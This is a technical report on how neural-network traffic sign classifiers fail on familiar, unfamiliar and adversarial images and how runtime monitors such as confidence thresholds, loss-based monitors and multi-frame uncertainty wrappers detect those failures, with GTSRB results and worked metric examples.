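# In-distribution errors, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs in traffic sign classification, and how they are detected

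## How a traffic sign classifier works and what a monitor adds

Traffic sign recognition means finding road signs in images from a vehicle's camera and identifying what each one means. It reached production cars in 2008, at first only for speed limits, and functions such as speed-limit warning use it today. The classifier is the part that names the sign. In current systems it is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that outputs one class from a fixed list of sign classes. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those calculations using thousands of labelled photographs.

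Researchers distinguish three kinds of failure. An in-distribution error is a wrong prediction on an image from the training distribution, the source from which the training images could have been randomly drawn. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image from any other source, such as a photo of a sign type that isn't on the classifier's list, even if the prediction is right. An adversarial input is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the original sign. A monitor runs beside the classifier and accepts or rejects each prediction, ideally catching all three.

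### From camera frame to predicted class

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete recognition system that runs on a small computer inside a car. A first network, the detector, draws a box around every region of the video frame that looks like a sign, without classifying it. The system discards boxes too small to read and widens the others slightly to keep the sign's border and some background. It then cuts out each box and rescales the crop to a fixed size. Only this crop goes to the classifier, here a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) that chooses among 41 sign categories.

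A passing car films the same sign many times, so the system also takes a vote across the last five classified crops of each sign. It settles on a label once that label has appeared often enough and with high enough average confidence. The vote raised classification accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over classifying each frame separately. The benchmark used in most sign research tests the classifier on one crop at a time, without the detector or the vote.

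*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the layers of a small network that classifies German traffic signs. The crop enters as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The first layer slides 16 small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights that gives a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge between red and white. The layer then sets all negative results to zero. Next, the network averages each 2 × 2 block of values, which halves the width and height. A second round with 32 filters and another averaging step produces 32 maps of 8 × 8 values, or 2,048 numbers. The next layer computes 128 different weighted sums of all 2,048 numbers and again sets negative results to zero. The last layer turns these 128 values into 43 numbers, one for each sign class.

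The 128 numbers are the feature vector, a late layer's representation of the image. The 43 numbers are the logits, or raw class scores. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the two stages as z = f(x) and o = h(z), where x is the image, z the feature vector and o the list of logits. Training shapes f so that the classes are easier to separate by feature vector than by raw pixels.

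A function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For class i out of 43 the formula is

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o₄₃)]

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, a classifier with only three classes, speed limits 30, 50 and 80, might output logits of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The classifier predicts "30" with a confidence of 86.7%.

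The probabilities add up to 100% for any image, even a photograph of a tree, because the list of 43 classes has no entry for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 2, 0 and −2 give the same three probabilities as 5, 3 and 1, even though every class scores three points lower. The logits therefore show how strongly the image matched any of the classes, but the confidence does not.

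### The German benchmark and the accuracy of classifiers on it

Most of the evidence on sign classifiers comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). To build it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues filmed about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs, then kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes, ranging from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) gives the usual split as 39,209 training and 12,630 test images.

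All images of a given physical sign went into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier is never tested on a sign it trained on. The test signs still count as in-distribution because they were filmed with the same camera, in the same country and during the same months as the training signs. The selection also left out 27 classes of sign that stood along the same roads. These signs are OOD inputs for a GTSRB classifier, which cannot give any of them as an answer.

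Accuracy on the benchmark was already very high in 2011. In the competition that Stallkamp and colleagues report, a committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The best human participant scored 99.22%, and the human average was 98.84%. Recent single networks have similar accuracy. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured 99.2% for a ResNet-50 and 97.9% for a small five-layer network on 2,000 of the test images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues got between 96.0% and 99.5% from four standard networks, and 99.99% after adding written descriptions of the signs as a second training signal. Small networks can still be much less accurate. A compact network for in-car hardware in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) reached only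 88.4%.

These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on images from other sources. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a network that scored 99.9% on GTSRB but between 77% and 89% on computer-generated sign pictures. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled a worldwide collection with 454 sign categories and warned that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to real driving. Mishra and colleagues found that three published systems lost 20 to 30 points on a standard score for locating and labelling signs when tested on continuous video instead of still images.

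### Three research fields for three kinds of failure

It doesn't matter to a driver which of the three failures caused a misread sign, but researchers have studied them in three separate fields, each with its own test procedure. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) describes this division.

Predictive uncertainty is the oldest of the fields, and most of its methods were first developed for regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Its researchers try to assign high uncertainty to images from the training distribution that the network will get wrong. They concentrate on images near a decision boundary, the border in feature space between two predicted classes. In OOD detection, researchers usually train a network on one dataset, such as handwritten digits, then feed it images from another, such as photographs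 of house numbers, and test whether the detector can tell the two sources apart. Researchers in adversarial detection run known attacks on clean test images and ask the detector to separate the altered images from the originals.

Of the 34 methods in the survey's comparison table, only one, a distance measure from Lee and colleagues, had been tested on both OOD and adversarial images by 2020. The standard test sets were general images such as handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of animals and vehicles.

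The separation caused a technical problem. A method that suits one kind of failure can rest on an assumption that fails for another, so a good published score in one field is weak evidence of how the method performs in the other two. Lust and Condurache give the example of ensembles, which are groups of networks that are trained slightly differently and process the same image. Their answers diverge near a decision boundary because the boundary is in a slightly different place for each network. Adversarial inputs often lie far from any boundary, and networks with the same training data tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks, so the ensemble may agree on the wrong answer.

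### What a monitor reads

A monitor can use the image, the classifier's internal layers or its output. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts existing designs by these same three sources.

A monitor that takes the image as input can work without the classifier. One common design uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress training photographs and rebuild them. If the autoencoder rebuilds an image badly, the image probably differs from the training photographs, though the difference might not mislead the classifier.

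A monitor that reads the network's internal layers usually compares the new image's feature vector with stored feature vectors from the training images. It raises an alarm if the new vector lies far from those of the predicted class. This requires access to the network's internal values and often a store of reference data.

Of the places a monitor can read, the output requires the least computation. In the simplest case, the monitor compares the confidence with a fixed limit, which takes almost no computation. However, confidence tends to be too high, as Lust and Condurache note, so wrong answers can look as certain as right ones. Some monitors use more than one of these places. In feature squeezing, the classifier processes the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and the monitor raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

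### How to measure a monitor

A monitor computes one score per image, whatever data it reads. In this report, a higher score means a more suspicious image. The monitor rejects the prediction if the score reaches a threshold and accepts it otherwise. A lower threshold catches more failures but also rejects more good predictions.

A monitor raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct prediction, and misses a detection when it accepts a bad case. A bad case is one the monitor is meant to reject, which depending on the study means a wrong prediction, an OOD image or an adversarial image. OOD studies generally count every alarm on an in-distribution image as false, even if the classifier misread the sign, so false alarm rates from different fields are not directly comparable.

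Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 40 are wrong, and a monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | 30 (detections) | 10 (missed detections) | 40 |
| Prediction right | 48 (false alarms) | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 48 out of 960, or 5%. Precision, the share of rejections that were justified, is 30 out of 78, or 38%. The monitor made the right choice in 942 of 1,000 cases, but this figure is misleading because a monitor that never rejects anything would be right in 960 cases and catch no errors.

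The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this trap by using all four cells of the table. With TP for detections, FN for missed detections, FP for false alarms and TN for correct acceptances, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect monitor gets 1 and guessing gets 0. The monitor in the table gets 0.51.

All these figures change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 83%.

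An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use in a car. Many studies therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the bad cases, and report the share of good cases it wrongly rejects. Some papers label the good cases "positive" instead. The monitor then accepts 95% of the good cases, and the false positive rate is the share of bad cases it wrongly accepts.

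Work on predictive uncertainty also uses the expected calibration error, which measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and average the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If a group of 100 predictions has a mean confidence of 95% and 88 of them are right, its gap is 7 percentage points.

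The rarity of bad cases strongly affects some of these measures but not others. Lust and Condurache report that studies usually test on equal numbers of good and bad cases, and they caution that AUROC can mislead when the numbers are unequal. With 500 of each, a monitor with the same 75% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate would have a precision of 94% and an MCC of 0.71. Errors on ordinary signs are much rarer. The ResNet-50 of Saxena and colleagues, at 99.2% accuracy, misread about 16 of its 2,000 test images. The same monitor would catch 12 of those errors and reject about 99 correct predictions, for a precision of 11% and an MCC of 0.27. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings.

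## In-distribution errors on familiar signs

Even a classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies one familiar sign image in a hundred. Some of these errors come from photographs that have lost too much detail, and others from signs that look almost the same or rarely appear in the training data. The usual way to detect them is to reject low-confidence predictions, which catches many errors but misses those made with high confidence.

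### Why classifiers misread familiar signs

In the GTSRB competition, every method that Stallkamp and colleagues compared had its lowest accuracy on the smallest images, where the digits of a speed limit or the icon on a warning sign run together. The algorithms also did worse on very large images, which show signs close to the car. These signs move quickly across the frame, so they can look smeared or doubled. The best human participant, by contrast, read every image larger than 45 pixels correctly.

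Glare can remove the feature that identifies a sign. The winning committee of networks made about 68 errors on the test images, and more than 15% of them came from a single physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. It misread about half the images of that sign because they were so over-exposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more errors, and two others came from badly placed bounding boxes that left the sign off-centre in the crop. People read all of these images easily.

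Many classes also look very similar. Speed limit signs share a red ring and differ only in their digits, while danger signs share a red-bordered triangle and differ only in their icon. Stallkamp and colleagues found that most methods' errors clustered in these two groups, and that the methods mostly mistook one sign for another in the same group. The committee classified 99.07% of danger signs correctly, compared with 99.89% of the simpler blue mandatory signs. Speed limits caused over 70% of the best human participant's errors. People also confused the exclamation mark of the general danger sign with the traffic light icon. They confused the winding road with the leaping deer because both icons have dark pixels along a diagonal.

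Networks sometimes confuse signs that a person would not. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports that networks often mixed up mopeds and bicycles, which is unsurprising. But they also read the "overtaking" sign as the one for animal-drawn vehicles, although only the overtaking sign contains red.

Some of the most likely confusions are also among the most dangerous. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible GTSRB confusion from 0 to 2 by how dangerous it is. It gives a 1 for reading a 30 sign as 20 and a 2 for reading it as 50 or 80.

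Imbalanced training data can also cause errors. Some GTSRB classes have almost ten times as many images as others, and speed limits make up a third of the dataset. A simple linear classifier in the competition often misclassified other round signs as speed limits, which Stallkamp and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees built from different random samples, had similar overall accuracy without this bias.

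The training images also lack variety because each physical sign appears in 30 of them, so the whole training set shows only about 1,300 signs. A class with the minimum of nine signs has six or seven in the training set and the rest in the test set. With so few examples, a network can overfit, meaning that it relies on accidental details of the training photographs, such as the trees behind a particular sign. Its accuracy then stays high on the training images but drops on new signs of the same class.

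Finally, the label may be wrong. Training on a mislabelled image pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and a correct prediction on a mislabelled test image is counted as an error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten common image, text and audio test sets. GTSRB may well have fewer label errors, but if 0.2% of its test labels were wrong, they could account for a quarter of the measured errors of a classifier with 99.2% accuracy.

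### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

Researchers distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the data and uncertainty that comes from the model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness or class overlap that would remain even if we knew exactly how likely each class is for a given image. If a crop is so small that 30 and 80 speed limit signs produce the same pixels, more training data will not settle which one it shows, but a new measurement can, such as a later frame from closer range.

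Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the class probabilities, and it should shrink as the training set grows. A network that learned a rare sign from seven examples can misclassify a sharp photograph of it, even when the sign is clear to a person.

*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) tests the effect of more training data on GTSRB, using a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of each class. After 1,000 training images, the lower bound barely reached 50% for any of ten test signs, and only one of the ten was a candidate for being trusted. After 10,000 images, the classifier could identify two more with confidence, but for another sign the bounds were still too wide to give a reliable probability. The improvement shows that much of the early uncertainty was epistemic. The image of the sign that remained uncertain might have been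 ambiguous, or the classifier might have needed more data.

The classifier's output doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible either. Probabilities of 69% for "30" and 31% for "80" can come from a blurred image or from a network that never learned the difference properly. A monitor can reject the prediction in both cases, but an engineer who wants to prevent the error needs to know whether to improve the camera or collect more photographs.

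### Rejecting predictions with low confidence

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the standard test for errors. It measures how well a classifier's highest softmax probability, used alone and without changing the classifier, separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The paper's image tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects and animals in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

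| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | AUROC for detecting errors | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Wrong predictions on digits had an average confidence of 86%, so confidence is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. It is still useful for ranking predictions, because correct ones usually have even higher confidence. When errors are rare, however, many of the alarms can be false. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are real errors, averaged across all detection rates. For errors on digits it was 48%, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing, but about half the alarms would still be false on average.

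Suppose the three highest logits for a crop are 6.0 for "30", 5.2 for "80" and 1.0 for "50", and the other classes are too low to matter. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.31 and 0.005. The classifier predicts "30" with a confidence of 0.69, and a monitor that requires at least 0.9 rejects the prediction. The rejection is a false alarm if the sign is really a 30 and a detected error if it is an 80.

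The confidence depends mainly on the gap between the two highest logits. When only two classes have non-negligible probability, a confidence of 0.9 requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Here the gap is 0.8. If the logit for "80" fell from 5.2 to 3.5, the confidence would rise to 0.92 and the monitor would accept the prediction.

### Calibration and confident errors

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides all logits by the same constant, which engineers choose using images outside the training set.

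Temperature scaling makes confidence easier to interpret but doesn't identify individual errors. Suppose that glare on an 80 sign causes the classifier to output logits of 9.0 for "30", 5.2 for "80" and 1.0 for "50". The classifier predicts "30" with a confidence of 0.98, and the monitor accepts it. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.86, so the monitor now rejects the error. But it also rejects every correct prediction with the same logits, and lowering the required confidence enough to accept those predictions would mean accepting the error too.

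Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. If it makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.98, about 20 are wrong, and a monitor with a confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts all 20. Calibration doesn't help the monitor pick out these errors, because it describes groups of predictions rather than individual ones.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain the blind spot geometrically. In one network they examined, the feature vector has 768 numbers, which softmax reduces to a single confidence value. For any given image, small changes to the vector affect the confidence along only one direction, and small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave the confidence almost the same. An unusual feature vector can therefore have the same confidence as a normal one, so a detector needs other information to tell them apart.

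### A second network that predicts high loss

A second network that learns where the classifier tends to fail can provide such information. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues tested this on GTSRB at the chipmaker Infineon in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022). Their monitor processes each image before the classifier does, and either passes it on or rejects it.

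The training signal comes from the loss, the number that the classifier's own training tries to minimise. With the standard cross-entropy loss it is

L = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In the first example above, the loss is 0.38 if the sign is a 30 and 1.18 if it is an 80. For the confident error caused by glare, it is 3.8. A wrong prediction means that the true class has a probability below 0.5, so its loss is always above 0.693. Correct predictions with low confidence can also exceed that value.

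Scholz and colleagues held out 7,840 images, 20% of the training set, and ran the trained classifier on them. They needed images the classifier hadn't trained on because training reduces errors on the images it uses, which hides the classifier's weak points. They labeled each held-out image as high-loss or low-loss and trained the monitor to predict the label from the image alone. The classifier and the monitor had the same small design with 85,000 parameters.

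The loss threshold was difficult to choose. A value just under 0.693 would separate errors from most correct predictions, but it left too few high-loss images to train the monitor. The reported GTSRB results use 0.005, which counts an image as high-loss whenever the true class has a probability below 99.5%. Many correct predictions therefore count as high-loss too.

The team compared the monitor with a simple rule that rejects any prediction with confidence below 0.8. The last two rows of the table were derived from their published figures.

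| | Loss-based monitor | Confidence limit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 77.87% | 75.95% |
| Share of all images rejected | 44.69% | 14.81% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 41% | 8% |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The simple rule was clearly better overall. It caught nearly as many errors with about a fifth of the false alarms, and the predictions it accepted were more reliable. The loss-based monitor had one advantage. As intended, it caught errors at every level of confidence, including some above 0.8, where the simple rule accepts every prediction. Scholz and colleagues argue that these high-confidence errors matter most because a vehicle wouldn't act on low-confidence predictions.

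However, the monitor rejected three sign classes entirely, each of which made up less than 1% of the dataset. It reduced confusion between speed limits only slightly, and errors increased in two danger-sign classes. The classifier was also weak, with an accuracy of 90.48%, and a fifth of the training images had been set aside for the monitor. A stronger classifier would make fewer errors, leaving the monitor even fewer examples to learn from.

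### How far newer predictors improve on confidence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found only modest improvements over plain confidence for ordinary image classifiers. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether error detection on CIFAR-10 would improve by adding the distance between the network's feature vector for an image and the average feature vector of the predicted class. Confidence alone detected errors with an AUROC of 92.3%, and distance alone with 82.2%. A score combining confidence, distance and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes) reached 88.1%, which is worse than confidence alone. The study used one network from one training run and a deliberately simple distance.

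A possible reason for this result, based on Shin and Kim's analysis, is that the logits are computed from feature vectors that training has already arranged by class. The distance to the predicted class therefore mostly repeats information already in the confidence.

Their own detector, CANARY, first removes from an image's feature vector the 512 directions in which the training images' feature vectors vary most. It then compares the remainder with the remainders of correctly classified training images from the predicted class, and uses the distance to the 100th nearest one as its score. A weighted formula combines this score with the confidence.

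Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 existing scores, including plain confidence, on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The test images were corrupted or unusual views of known classes, which makes them harder than in-distribution images. Across three networks, plain confidence had AUROCs of 85.4%, 85.3% and 83.2%, and CANARY's were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points higher. On the first network, all 18 other scores did worse than plain confidence. CANARY's gains were largest where plain confidence did worst, so it may offer little improvement for a well-trained sign classifier.

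CANARY also can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, such as an 80 sign so blurred that it looks like an ordinary 30. Sign classifiers are prone to this kind of confusion.

Training a predictor directly on a model's errors has worked better with vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions. *ViLU* (2025) found that such a predictor detected failures better than a confidence baseline on 13 image datasets.

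In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of making recognition more reliable. They added simulated camera failures to images from two public datasets. Detectors for misclassified and corrupted images discarded a large share of the images that the classifier would have misread. Atif and colleagues note that the detectors can also discard images the classifier would have read correctly, a trade-off Scholz and colleagues also encountered.

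### Which signs a network is most likely to confuse

Engineers can work out in advance which confusions to expect, instead of judging each image. A classifier with 43 classes can make 43 × 42 = 1,806 different confusions. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg ranked all of them for a GTSRB network in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), using only the network's training images.

For each class, they collected the 43 logits of every training image and calculated the mean and the covariance, which describes how the logits vary together. They then measured how far apart each pair of classes lies using the Bhattacharyya distance. For classes a and b with means μₐ and μ_b, covariances Σₐ and Σ_b, and average covariance Σ, it is

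d = ⅛ (μₐ − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μₐ − μ_b) + ½ ln[ |Σ| / √(|Σₐ| |Σ_b|) ]

The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the two classes differ in spread. Dividing by the largest distance found between any pair gives the vulnerability score:

v = 1 − d / d_max

A score near 1 means the network has learned to treat the two signs as similar. Agarwal and colleagues called the top quarter of scores high, the middle half moderate, and the bottom quarter low.

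The network then misread 388 of 10,000 test images. Of these errors, 284 were high-vulnerability confusions, 103 were moderate and 1 was low. The high-vulnerability group made up a quarter of the possible confusions but accounted for 73% of the errors. The pattern held when the team changed the brightness or contrast or added blur or noise. With noise, 564 errors were high-vulnerability, 197 were moderate and 27 were low.

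The ranking is limited as a forecast of errors because it gives the same score to misreading a 30 as an 80 and an 80 as a 30, although one mistake may be more common. It also does not account for how often each sign appears, and common classes such as speed limits have more chances to be misread. Most importantly, it cannot be used to tell whether a particular prediction is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues added six more networks to catch individual errors. One classified the shape of the sign and another its main colours. The other four were specialists for speed limits and other prohibitions, danger signs, mandatory signs, and signs that end a restriction. The system accepted the original prediction only if it matched the outputs of the shape network, the colour network and, if there was one for that type of sign, the specialist network.

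The error rate fell from 3.88% to 0.69% of accepted predictions, while the system gave no answer for 5.61% of images. These figures imply that it caught 323 of the 388 errors and rejected 238 correct predictions, for a detection rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%. This looks much better than the results of Scholz and colleagues, but the classifiers were different, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't test a simple confidence limit for comparison.

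The extra networks caught the single low-vulnerability error and 94% of the moderate ones, but only 79% of the high-vulnerability ones, or 69% with added noise. Shape and colour checks can't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign, so the system has to rely on the specialist, which has to tell apart the same similar digits as the original classifier.

### Combining several frames of the same sign

As a car approaches a sign, a later frame may show detail that an earlier one lacked. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies this in a monitor developed at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute. The monitor, called an "uncertainty wrapper", estimates the probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

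The basic wrapper works on one frame. It uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about conditions that affect image quality, such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens, to sort images into groups with similar error rates. Each group must contain at least 200 images from a separate calibration set, and the wrapper reports an upper limit on the group's error rate at 99.9% confidence. The limit is conservative for small groups. If a group had 200 independent images and no errors, a standard binomial calculation would still give an upper limit of about 3.4%.

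The extended version keeps a record of all frames of the same sign and takes a majority vote on the class, with the latest prediction breaking ties. It then gives the decision tree four additional facts:

- the share of frames that agree with the voted answer
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different classes predicted
- the total certainty of the frames that agree

To test it, Groß and colleagues divided the 1,307 image series in the GTSRB training set into training, calibration and test groups. They added nine kinds of simulated damage, including haze, dirt and motion blur, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. Each test series had ten frames.

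Single frames had an error rate of 7.89%. Voting across frames reduced it to 5.57% on average over all ten positions, and to 3.69% at the tenth frame. The vote made no difference in the first two frames, because the latest prediction decides ties. Single-frame errors also became rarer as the car got closer and the images got larger, which explains part of the fall by the tenth frame.

The team judged the uncertainty estimates by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome, counted as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A lower score is better. If the wrapper estimates a 31% chance of error, the squared difference is 0.10 when the answer is correct and 0.48 when it is wrong.

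Assigning the average error rate of 5.57% to every voted prediction would give a score of 0.0526, where lower is better. The basic wrapper, which uses only the current frame, scored 0.0498, and the extended version scored 0.0356. Most of the improvement therefore came from using earlier frames. Two of the four additional facts, the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty, were enough to reach the same score.

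Groß and colleagues also tried simpler ways of combining the single-frame estimates. One was to multiply them, so that three frames with a 10% chance of error each give 0.1%. This is only valid if the errors are independent, but errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, so the results were much too optimistic. Another was to take the highest estimate of any frame. This was safe but too pessimistic, and its Brier score of 0.0588 was worse than that from assigning the same average to every case.

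The extended wrapper placed 65.9% of predictions in the group with the lowest estimated chance of error, 0.72%. The basic wrapper's best group held about half as many predictions, with an estimated chance of error more than twice as high. A vehicle could accept the predictions in the best group and wait for more frames before acting on the rest. However, the study didn't compare the wrappers with the classifier's own softmax confidence, and the damage to the images was simulated. A real car would also need to measure conditions such as dirt on the lens before the wrapper could use them.

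## Out-of-distribution inputs the classifier never learned

A classifier trained on German signs may encounter a Belgian sign, an advertisement that looks like a road sign, or a speed limit sign missing from its training set. It still assigns each of them to one of its 43 classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to flag such inputs by measuring how much an image, or the network's response to it, differs from those seen in training. They are good at rejecting images that look nothing like a sign, but have more difficulty with unfamiliar signs because these share colours, shapes and digits with the signs in the training set.

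### Novel classes and changes in appearance

The training distribution gives every image x a probability density, p(x), which is high for images like those in the training set. An image counts as OOD if its density is very low. Nobody can calculate p(x) exactly, because the training set is only a sample. A generative model, which learns to produce images like its training examples, can estimate it. However, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) note in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* that such models assign a higher likelihood to some unfamiliar datasets than to familiar ones. Most detectors therefore use a substitute score that is easier to compute and should rise as p(x) falls.

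Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define two ways in which new data can differ from the training data. The first is covariate shift:

P_train(x) ≠ P_new(x), but P_train(y | x) = P_new(y | x)

Here y is the class. The images look different, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. A stop sign half covered in snow is still a stop sign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists typical causes, including a camera that blurs images, heavier rain or fog than the designers planned for, and a car imported from another country.

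The second is semantic shift, in which P(y | x) changes, usually because of a novel class. GTSRB includes speed limits of 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120, but not 40, so a German "40" sign belongs to a novel class for a GTSRB classifier. Hodge and colleagues also count a change in a label's meaning as semantic shift, as when a new traffic law redefines an existing sign.

Under covariate shift, the correct label is still one the classifier can choose, so its prediction may be correct and rejecting it may be a false alarm. The monitor should always reject an input from a novel class, because every label the classifier could give it is wrong. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should both cope with changes in appearance and reject new classes.

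A Belgian sign is a case of covariate shift if it has the same meaning as a German sign but a slightly different pictogram, and it belongs to a novel class if it has no German counterpart.

Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD inputs. A Belgian sign is near because it shares most of its visual features with German signs, and a photograph of a cat is far. Near inputs are harder to detect. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) found this with general images in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested their detector, ODIN, on pictures from another collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN wrongly accepted 17% of the new pictures when they were cropped to a small fragment, and 44% when they were shrunk whole, which made them more like the training images.

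It is not entirely settled which inputs count as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market, which is clearly outside the conditions the car was designed for. They also treat a rare European sign as OOD if it appears in too few training images for the network to learn it. By the definition above, however, the rare sign still comes from the training distribution, so misreading it is an in-distribution error.

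### Unfamiliar signs in street video

Mishra and colleagues trained their in-car system, Edge-TSR, on night-time photographs of 41 sign categories, then tested it on a video of unfamiliar signs from Indian roads. The video has 4,413 frames and 2,181 labelled appearances of signs. Some of these signs belong to the 41 categories but have unusual shapes, materials or lettering (covariate shift). Others belong to categories outside the 41 (novel classes).

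Edge-TSR found and correctly labelled only 37.05% of the signs, compared with 75.33% in dense city traffic and 62.10% on unlit rural roads. The standard localisation score for the network that locates the signs fell much less, from 73.12% in dense traffic to 59.44%, so most of the loss came from the classifier. Mishra and colleagues discuss the two kinds of unfamiliar sign separately but give one score for both, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters because they suggest a different remedy for each: more varied training images for unusual versions of known signs, and a way to reject inputs from novel classes.

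Edge-TSR can output "unknown", and in one frame it did so with 91% confidence for a large directional board whose format was missing from the training data. It labelled two other directional boards "direction" with 50% and 52% confidence, but it also gave that label to a decorative blue board with white text, with 89% confidence. A monitor that rejects predictions below 80% confidence would reject the 50% and 52% predictions but accept the one for the decorative board.

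Voting across frames removes intermittent errors, but an unfamiliar object can produce the same error in every frame. The vote requires an average confidence above 60%, and the classifier's confidence on the decorative board is well above that, so the system would accept the wrong label and keep it in later frames.

### Why a softmax classifier answers with a known class

Training does not penalize the network for high confidence on a "40" sign, because the loss depends on the probability of the true class and the network has no class for "40". The red ring and the "0" match patterns that the network learned from other speed limit signs, so the logits for those classes rise and one of the classes gets the highest probability.

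A classifier can assign high confidence to an image far from all its training data. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, describe a classifier trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that labels a deer as a car with high confidence. They attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which grows so fast that a moderate lead in the logits becomes a probability close to 1.

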